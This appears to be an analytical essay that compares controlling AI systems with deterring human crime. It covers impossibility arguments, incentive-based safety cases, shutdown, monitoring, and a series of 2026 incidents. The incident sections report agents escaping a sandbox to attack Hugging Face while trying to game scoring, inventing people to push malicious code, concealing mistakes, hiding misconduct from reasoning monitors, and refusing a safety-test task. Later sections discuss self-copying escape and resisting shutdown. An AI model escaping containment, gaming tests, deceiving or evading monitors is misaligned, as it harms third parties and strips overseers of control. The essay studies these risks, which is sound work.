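In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2022) tries to prove that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He complains that researchers are trying to solve the problem of control without first showing that it can be solved. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might behave under each.

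| Type of control | What the car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" |
|---|---|
| Explicit | stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because exercise would be good for the passenger |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining that we order the system to disobey. Whether it obeys or disobeys, it has disobeyed. The logic is sound, but a soldier couldn't carry out that order either, and no army would conclude that it had lost control of him. Yampolskiy's point about delegated control is more serious. A system that does what it thinks best for us may be safe, but we are no longer in charge. The two types of control in between give up some safety for some control, so humanity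 is "either protected or respected, but not both".

He also argues that an AI system that obeys everyone will obey murderers, while one that refuses murderers deprives the rest of us of the freedom to use it as we see fit. But control doesn't have to be all or nothing. A bank's customers can't withdraw one another's money, and they don't usually feel that they have lost control of their own. Somebody has to decide which orders an AI system should refuse, and may decide badly, but that is a familiar problem of government and doesn't make control impossible.

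He also relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that implies no general procedure can check every possible program for safety. The usual reply is that developers only have to check the program they designed to be safe. Yampolskiy doubts that they will design it that way. A leading AI conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, the chance that they would build the first general AI is only about 9 per cent. But conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system. And even if careless developers built it, the theorem wouldn't rule out checking that particular program, because it only rules out a single method that works for all programs.

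Yampolskiy's simplest and most persuasive argument is that "you cannot indefinitely control something smarter than you", as he told the podcast Triggernometry in April 2026. He agreed with the host that a race of squirrels could not control humans. He said that anyone who promises to control superintelligence is offering a "perpetual safety device", which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine because it must never make a mistake, and there might be no recovering from the first one.

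### No guarantee, but perhaps a low risk

These arguments are about full control. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and concludes that it is unattainable. By that definition, parents don't have complete control over their children, nor do generals over their armies. Showing that nobody can guarantee safety doesn't show that the risk must be high.

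Yampolskiy replies that with threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that we need a much lower risk than we accept from ordinary crime, but how low it is still matters a great deal. Small yearly risks add up, as they do with repeated attacks, but the total can stay low if the yearly risk falls fast enough. It would have to keep falling while AI systems became more capable, and nobody has shown how to do that.

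Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He writes that people could trade some capability for some control and have a system that is very useful and presents "only a limited degree of risk". According to Scientific American, he agrees that only probabilistic solutions are possible and thinks they may still be better than nothing.

The premise that AI would be at least as hard to control as malicious people is also open to doubt. Yampolskiy quotes a writer named Baumann, who argues that developers can choose an AI system's structure, its goals and its contact with the outside world. A prison governor can't do that with a prisoner. But Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that developers don't write the goals of current systems into code. They train the systems on enormous amounts of data and then study what they have made, so they have much less choice than Baumann suggests.

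### One AI system or many

Law among people depends partly on the rough equality of power that Hobbes described. But Grace's argument can hold even if humans are weak, as long as no AI system, or group that acts together, is stronger than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky and Soares think one system might quickly overtake its competitors and control the world, though they call it a hard question.

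Having several AI systems doesn't help if they act together against us. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson doubts that they would, since clever people could in principle unite against everyone else but don't think of themselves as a group. Another commenter replies that the result may look much the same to us even if the AI systems don't unite. For example, two armies might fight over a town without either caring about the people who live there.

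Yampolskiy thinks that several AI systems would be harder to make safe than one, while Grace thinks that having several can protect us. Both could be right. If each of ten equally powerful systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is, but only about a three in a million chance that most of them are. The safe systems could then probably restrain the dangerous ones, if they were willing to defend us. But if all ten are copies of the same model, they will probably share the same faults, and the chance that most of them are dangerous is close to 5 per cent. The protection therefore depends on whether the systems would fail for the same reason, as it does with two keyholders who have the same boss.

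### Whether harmful goals would arise at all

Everyone in this debate has to guess what goals AI systems will have. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists three premises that it calls "plausible but not certain". They are that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfect ones, and that some of the imperfect ones will deliberately seek power over humans. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the figure is about 13 per cent.

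An AI system could acquire a harmful goal without anyone intending it to. Carlsmith describes developers who train a sophisticated system by giving it bananas when it behaves well. The system may learn exactly what good behaviour is but still care only about bananas, in which case it will behave well only while doing so gets it more bananas. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that a system which often finds power useful might come to want power for its own sake, as some people do. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that the values of a very general AI agent would emerge from its experience and could keep changing. It also predicts that we would have no more of a common framework for agreeing on values with such agents than we have with other animals.

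Sceptics find this too speculative. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises it as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". A more sympathetic review in Lawfare says that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Guive says that most leading AI models seem to have values much closer to his own than the average person does. That is mildly reassuring, but he is judging by what the models write, which is weak evidence of their intentions, just as a person's good words are weak evidence of theirs.

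Most of the goals people fear an AI system might have are not malicious. Yampolskiy's example is a system that freezes the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and kills us as a side effect. It is like the builder who clears a roof by dropping a beam onto a pavement he knows is packed. In principle, people can bargain with such a system, since it would leave us alone if it had an easier way to achieve its goal. Guive thinks that even a system whose only goal is to get paperclips might earn money and buy them rather than start a risky revolt. But he concedes that people probably could not negotiate with an AI system that had a serial killer's goals. Offering it property would not remove its reason to kill, so people would have to deny it the means or stop it when it tried.

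## Which methods of restraint carry over to AI systems

Developers can penalise an AI system, shut it down, limit what it can reach or retrain it, which are versions of the methods societies use against dangerous people. But threats work on people because people have something to lose, and an AI system may have nothing it fears losing. Prison relies on a person having only one body, whereas an AI system can run as thousands of copies. A series of incidents in 2026 provides some evidence of how AI systems behave when the controls on them fail.

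### The incidents of 2026

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies theories of crime to 18 documented incidents in which AI agents broke rules set by developers, users or outsiders. The largest began at OpenAI, which was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside computers. They turned a software store inside it into a message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had built the environment and set the tasks, but nobody told the agents to attack the company.

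Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the discussion on the board concerned those 198. Hugging Face concluded that the attackers were probably looking for the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents most often joined because they were curious about the scoring and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked their method. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

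Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents' hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters switched off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two over 35. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade a real volunteer to accept malicious code into a software project, but the volunteer refused.

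Anthropic disclosed four incidents from similar tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing the situation as a simulation in its written reasoning. Another model stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company.

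None of these accounts describes an agent that aimed to injure anyone. According to the Institute, the agent that invented the false identities was trying "to complete the task it had been set". It is more like the builder who drops a beam to clear a roof without looking at the pavement than the one who aims the beam at his foreman. The comparison is loose, because an agent's written reasoning can be wrong about why it acted. In July Anthropic gave some weight to the models' statements that they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased.

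The incidents are much clearer evidence of failed containment. OpenAI ran its test without the safeguards it uses for its public products. One of its teams noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. Anthropic's partner left a connection open, and the Institute removed some barriers on purpose. We can't estimate from these cases how often agents misbehave, because the record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish. The Institute reported how many runs it carried out, but warns that its test conditions don't reflect how the public gets these models.

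### Opportunities and blocked routes

Theories that explain crime by opportunity fit the incidents best, because they don't depend on what the offender is like. Routine activity theory includes a guardian who protects the target, and later versions add a handler who restrains the offender and a manager who looks after the place. In the attack on Hugging Face, all three were missing or ineffective. OpenAI had no monitor checking the agents' reasoning, OpenAI's software store gave the agents a route to the outside, and Hugging Face's security system registered the signals but did not alert the staff on call. In the Institute's test, the volunteer who refused the code was a capable guardian.

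OpenAI says that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that the behaviour became a hundred times rarer when it ran agents with the controls it uses for its products. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that such results come from testing several measures together in one setting, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people who are under pressure to reach a goal but can't reach it by legitimate means will find other means. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found similar behavior in AI agents that had only been asked to fetch public data. After the normal download failed, the agents probed the providers' websites for weaknesses, without success. Lemieux and Abouzeid consider the match with Merton's theory only partial. Nobody has shown that the tasks in these incidents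 were impossible, and some of the Institute's agents broke the rules even when their instructions were correct.

If blocked goals do contribute, developers can reward agents for stopping, as OpenAI now does. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. It has no honest way to solve the task, but a 30 per cent chance of getting away with cheating. A score of 0.4 for reporting that it is stuck makes stopping the better choice. However, the agent will also give up on any task it has less than a 40 per cent chance of solving honestly, so the developer gets less work out of it.

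Theories of crime that depend on human feelings or ties carry over poorly to AI. A person may stay out of trouble for the sake of family, which an AI agent doesn't have. Another well-known theory attributes crime to poor self-control, but that is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's incidents, in which single agents kept going for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Situational prevention seems to carry over well, though it has its usual weakness, displacement, in which blocked offenders find another way. OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt the software store after a breakdown on 4 July, but the agents had a new board four days later. Clear rules also helped. In repeat tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorised. Such signs would be unlikely to stop an agent determined to do harm, so these results are weak evidence about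 how the same measures would work against one.

### The incentive condition

An AI system that did want to do harm might still hold back if it thought it would be caught. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, examine how developers could argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and one of the arguments relies on incentives. They expect a system to behave acceptably if

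*U(default) > P(caught) × U(caught) + (1 − P(caught)) × U(unacceptable)*

Here *U(default)* is the value the system puts on behaving well, *U(unacceptable)* the value it puts on succeeding in the harmful act, and *U(caught)* the value it puts on being caught before it succeeds. *P(caught)* is the chance of being caught if it uses its best available plan. This is the same choice model used for human deterrence. It requires only that the system behave as though it had preferences and weighed the odds, not that it have feelings. The developer must also secure the system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copied them could run the model where the incentives don't apply.

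Clymer and colleagues list four ways to satisfy the condition and compare each with a way of preventing crime. The last column shows how a developer might apply them.

| Change | Against crime | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Raise *U(default)* | make a crime-free life more appealing | reward good behaviour with money or computing power |
| Raise *P(caught)* | make it harder to get away with crime | reward other AI systems for reporting misconduct |
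| Lower *U(caught)* | punish more severely | shut the system down or withhold its reward |
| Lower *U(unacceptable)* | reduce what a successful crime pays | keep little of value within its reach |

They also describe a system trained to care only about a number that it can see and that never goes above 1. The developer sets the number at 0.9 by default, raises it towards 1 for good work, and drops it to 0 if the system is caught trying to cause harm. A successful attempt can raise the number to at most 1, so the system has reason to try only if its chance of being caught is below 10 per cent.

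The formula used for people gives this low threshold because the system has so little to gain. Suppose another system wants to remake the world and values success at 1,000, ordinary work at 1 and being caught at 0. It will try unless it is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be caught. If a penalty reduced the value of being caught to −100, the threshold would fall only to about 91 per cent. Limiting a system's ambitions can therefore lower the threshold far more than threatening it with a penalty.

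A developer who could reliably choose a system's ambitions might choose good ones and have little need for threats. Clymer and colleagues answer that it may be easier to train a system to maximise a number than to train it to be good, because a developer can specify the number exactly. They admit that the developer would still have to show that the training had worked and that the system had not picked up some other goal.

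Rewards that appeal to AI systems with a wide range of goals would have to be useful for many purposes, as money is, and a system could also use money to do harm. Paying AI systems to report one another has the same weakness as paying human guards to expose plots, because both may gain more by conspiring. Someone also has to check whether the systems' accusations are true.

Clymer and colleagues rate incentive arguments as weak to moderate because these depend on guesses about the system's goals. They also expect that a sufficiently superhuman system could get around the incentives. Still, unlike containment, incentives can work even if the developer would not catch every attempt.

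### Penalties that may not hurt

It is hard to find a penalty that would deter an AI system. The law professor Noam Kolt observes that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so a fine or a prison term may mean nothing to them. If so, being caught is no worse for them than behaving, and the threshold in the incentive condition rises to 100 per cent. Such a system is in the same position as the attacker with nothing to lose. So would be a system that expected its developer to replace it with a newer model next month whatever it did.

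A developer could try to give AI agents something to lose. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that this could backfire. An agent that manages someone's money but cares about its own may put its own interests first, and an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that many AI failures come from incompetence, which incentives don't fix. If a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy because the question is new to it, threatening it won't help. This objection is weaker for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their competence was part of the problem.

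Defence researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that deterrence would work at all against a powerful AI system outside human control. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that such a system might copy itself, manipulate information and obtain its own computing power, so sanctions, lawsuits and even military force could lose their effect. The paper adds that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might be caught, and that AI could make attacks much harder to trace.

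Generous and colleagues describe the system they have in mind as self-preserving, so it has something to lose. A state could in principle threaten to destroy it, but the threat is hard to carry out because destroying one copy leaves the others. If a system has copies on ten unrelated networks and the authorities have a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, their chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 per cent. Generous and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on preparation than on threats. They want governments to monitor for such systems and have response teams and equipment ready. They also want to stop training AI on public discussions of how to detect it, which they compare to handing an enemy one's war plans.

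### Whether courts should punish AI systems

In 2015 Swiss police seized an AI program that was part of an art project. The project gave the program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend online, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a gallery put on display. The authorities later returned the program and everything else they had seized, except the Ecstasy, to the program's creators.

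Abbott and Sarch (2019) use this case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether a court could convict an AI system itself. They focus on harms for which nobody else is criminally to blame, for example because people all over the world contributed to the program and none of them could have foreseen what it would do. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds apart from those of the people in them, so convicting an AI system is less strange than it sounds.

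Abbott and Sarch accept that criminal penalties would not deter present AI systems. But they argue that destroying a valuable system would hurt its owners and developers, who would then take more care. Official condemnation might also make victims feel vindicated. Abbott and Sarch are wary of the argument about victims, because it could mean giving in to a mob that wants revenge, whether or not revenge is just.

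They ultimately reject punishing AI because it would require radical legal changes, could confuse people about what guilt means, and might encourage claims that AI systems have legal rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people and, where necessary, wider civil liability. That seems the better approach as long as an AI system has an identifiable owner, because a court can influence the owner by fining him directly. Neither approach would do much about the uncontrolled system that worries Generous and colleagues, which may have no owner who can stop it.

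The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2024 for responding to harm by autonomous AI systems with measures modelled on deterrence. Lemieux and Abouzeid instead assign the duty of prevention entirely to people and organisations. An AI system doesn't control the reward it is trained on, the permissions it receives or the limits of its sandbox, so its developer or another human party has to carry out every measure aimed at the system.

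### Shutdown compared with prison

Shutting down an AI system is the closest counterpart to imprisonment, and in some respects it works better. A prisoner can assault other inmates or arrange crimes from his cell, and he may be more dangerous when he is released, but a program that isn't running can do none of these things. A developer can also stop every copy of a model on its own servers at once, while a state can't detain everyone who shares a murderer's character.

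False positives also do less harm with AI systems than with people. OpenAI now requires its staff to pause any suspicious activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes. If staff paused 1,000 harmless tasks for an hour each to stop one harmful task, they would lose 1,000 hours of computing. By the British estimate, a state would have to detain six people, possibly for years, to prevent one violent act. Pausing AI systems wrongs nobody unless they have interests that deserve protection. But Kolt notes that stopping an AI agent that does important work can be very expensive. If a hospital or a power company relied on one, staff might hesitate to switch it off on suspicion alone.

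Replacement is a much bigger problem with AI systems than with people, because models can be copied. When police arrest a drug dealer, whoever takes over the customers is a different person and may be less violent. If a developer stops one copy of a model and starts another to finish the job, the new copy has exactly the same faults. Stopping a single copy therefore prevents little unless the developer also changes the model, its task or its surroundings.

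If copies escape the developer's control, shutdown has to be almost complete. If one copy survives, and it and its descendants each make a new copy every hour, there will be 1,024 copies after ten hours. A prison that loses one inmate in a thousand has still prevented nearly all the harm its inmates would have done outside, but if a shutdown misses one copy in a thousand, there could be as many copies as before by the end of the day.

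Speed also leaves less time for an arrest. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 10 and 12 July. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents with it until 20 July, eight days after it had ended. A person spending half a minute on each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files would need more than 14 working weeks to review them. Developers therefore need automated monitors, but Kolt warns that an AI monitor can fail in the same ways as the agents it monitors.

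A system that is switched off is no use to its developers, so in practice they restrict its access instead. This is more like a prison with a workshop than a locked cell. The workshop needs deliveries, and each delivery is a chance to smuggle something out. OpenAI's agents needed the software store to install programs, and that store gave them a way to communicate and a route to the internet. Removing such connections makes a sandbox safer but limits what the agents inside can do.

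Using shutdown as a threat may conflict with using it as a restraint. If misconduct would get it shut down, a system that strongly wants to keep running has a reason to behave, but also a reason to hide its misconduct or interfere with the switch. A system that is indifferent to shutdown has no such reason to resist, but the threat won't deter it. Indifference seems preferable in a dangerous system, because a threat works only if the system weighs the odds as the developer expects. The developer can shut down an indifferent system without predicting how it will weigh them, as long as the system is still within the developer's reach.

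### Inspecting, testing and editing

Some researchers think AI systems will be much easier to control than people. A developer can choose what a system learns from and which of its responses to reward, and can examine or alter its internal workings. The developer can also restore the system to an earlier state and repeat an experiment without the system remembering the first attempt. A successful treatment also works on every copy. A $50 million treatment would be absurdly expensive for one prisoner but could be cheap for a model that millions of people use.

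An advantage of testing AI systems over people is that an AI system can be put in the same tempting situation a hundred times to see what it does. Probation officers watched Usman Khan's behaviour for eleven months but could not have tested him this way. If an AI system misbehaves in 8 per cent of runs, about the rate in the Institute's tests, 50 runs have a 98 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

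Rare misconduct is much harder to find. If a system misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, 122 runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, and a developer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. At that rate, a system that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave about 100 times a day. If the misconduct depends on a situation that the testers never thought of, extra runs will not reveal it unless they happen to include that situation.

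A system may also behave differently when it suspects a test, much as a prisoner may behave differently in front of a parole board. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In another experiment, the possibility of a test came up in a Google model's reasoning in 12 of 20 runs. Unlike a parole board, developers can investigate this by telling one copy that it is being watched and another that it isn't, then comparing the two, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

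Developers can look inside an AI model, but they learn less from doing so than one might expect. Kolt wrote in 2025 that agents can keep detailed records and that developers can read the intermediate reasoning an agent writes down, but that the models themselves were still largely black boxes. Researchers studying how models work had mostly used models far smaller than the commercial ones. Being able to edit every number in a model gives a person limited control if they don't know what most of the numbers do.

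Developers can undo mistakes in an AI system's training, but only if they notice them. Anthropic once trained an early version of a model on misbehaviour because of a weighting error, and restarted the training when it found out. A parent who had accidentally taught a child to lie could not start again with the same child. OpenAI controlled the rewards when it trained GPT-5.6 Sol, yet copies of the model included instructions to conceal future mistakes in summaries of their own work, and often followed those instructions. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. Its monitor, which checked 20 per cent of the samples, caught the problem six weeks later.

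Most people dislike hurting others before any court or employer tries to control them, and societies have had thousands of years to learn how people behave. An AI system, by contrast, may have to get its restraint entirely from training, and developers are still learning how to provide it. Developers have far more ways to influence an AI system than a government has to influence a citizen, but whether this gives them better control depends on how well they understand the effects.

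Easy control would also be dangerous, because the same methods would work for anyone who got hold of the system. A malicious person who stole the weights could retrain the model to suit himself. A government that replaced its officials with perfectly obedient AI systems would lose the people who might refuse an order or report a crime. If one official in ten is honest, a corrupt minister who needs 20 randomly chosen officials to keep quiet will probably be exposed, whereas 20 copies of a system that always obeys him would not report him.

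### When a penalty hides the misconduct

Developers can penalise a system during training. This resembles punishment, but it changes the system itself, whereas a threat gives a person a reason to hold back without changing him. Ideally the system then stops misbehaving, but it may stop only the misbehaviour that the developer can see.

Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for reasoning that openly expressed an intention to misbehave. The models learned to hide the intention and continued to misbehave. Anthropic similarly found that letting its grading affect the written reasoning of one line of models had "substantially damaged" its ability to monitor them. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the models' response with restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend, as when a drug dealer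 switches to more cautious methods, but they don't claim that the cause is the same.

Penalising a model for misconduct that a monitor finds in its reasoning can make misconduct appear to fall much more than it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of its tasks and reveals this in its reasoning half the time, so the monitor catches it in 5 per cent of tasks. After the developer introduces the penalty, the model misbehaves in 6 per cent of tasks and reveals it in one case out of 12, so the monitor catches it in only 0.5 per cent. Detected misconduct has fallen by 90 per cent, but actual misconduct has fallen by 40 per cent, and undetected misconduct has risen from 5 to 5.5 per cent of tasks.

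This is a serious problem for Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal if an AI system can be penalised only in training. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest keeping the signals that a developer penalises separate from those it monitors. For example, a developer could leave the model's written reasoning out of the score and use what it finds there to correct the task or the reward that led to the misconduct. It is hard to keep the two fully separate, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging misconduct may also end up with a model that has learned to avoid detection.

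Training away every departure from instructions would also remove some useful ones. In an Anthropic experiment, one agent declined to invent new kinds of misbehaviour for a safety test and expressed discomfort in its written reasoning. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also declined, and staff noticed only three days afterwards. Lemieux and Abouzeid think it is better to keep such refusals visible and within agreed limits, and to let a responsible person overrule them. The agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face also went against what hundreds of others were doing, and a system trained only to go along with others would have joined in.
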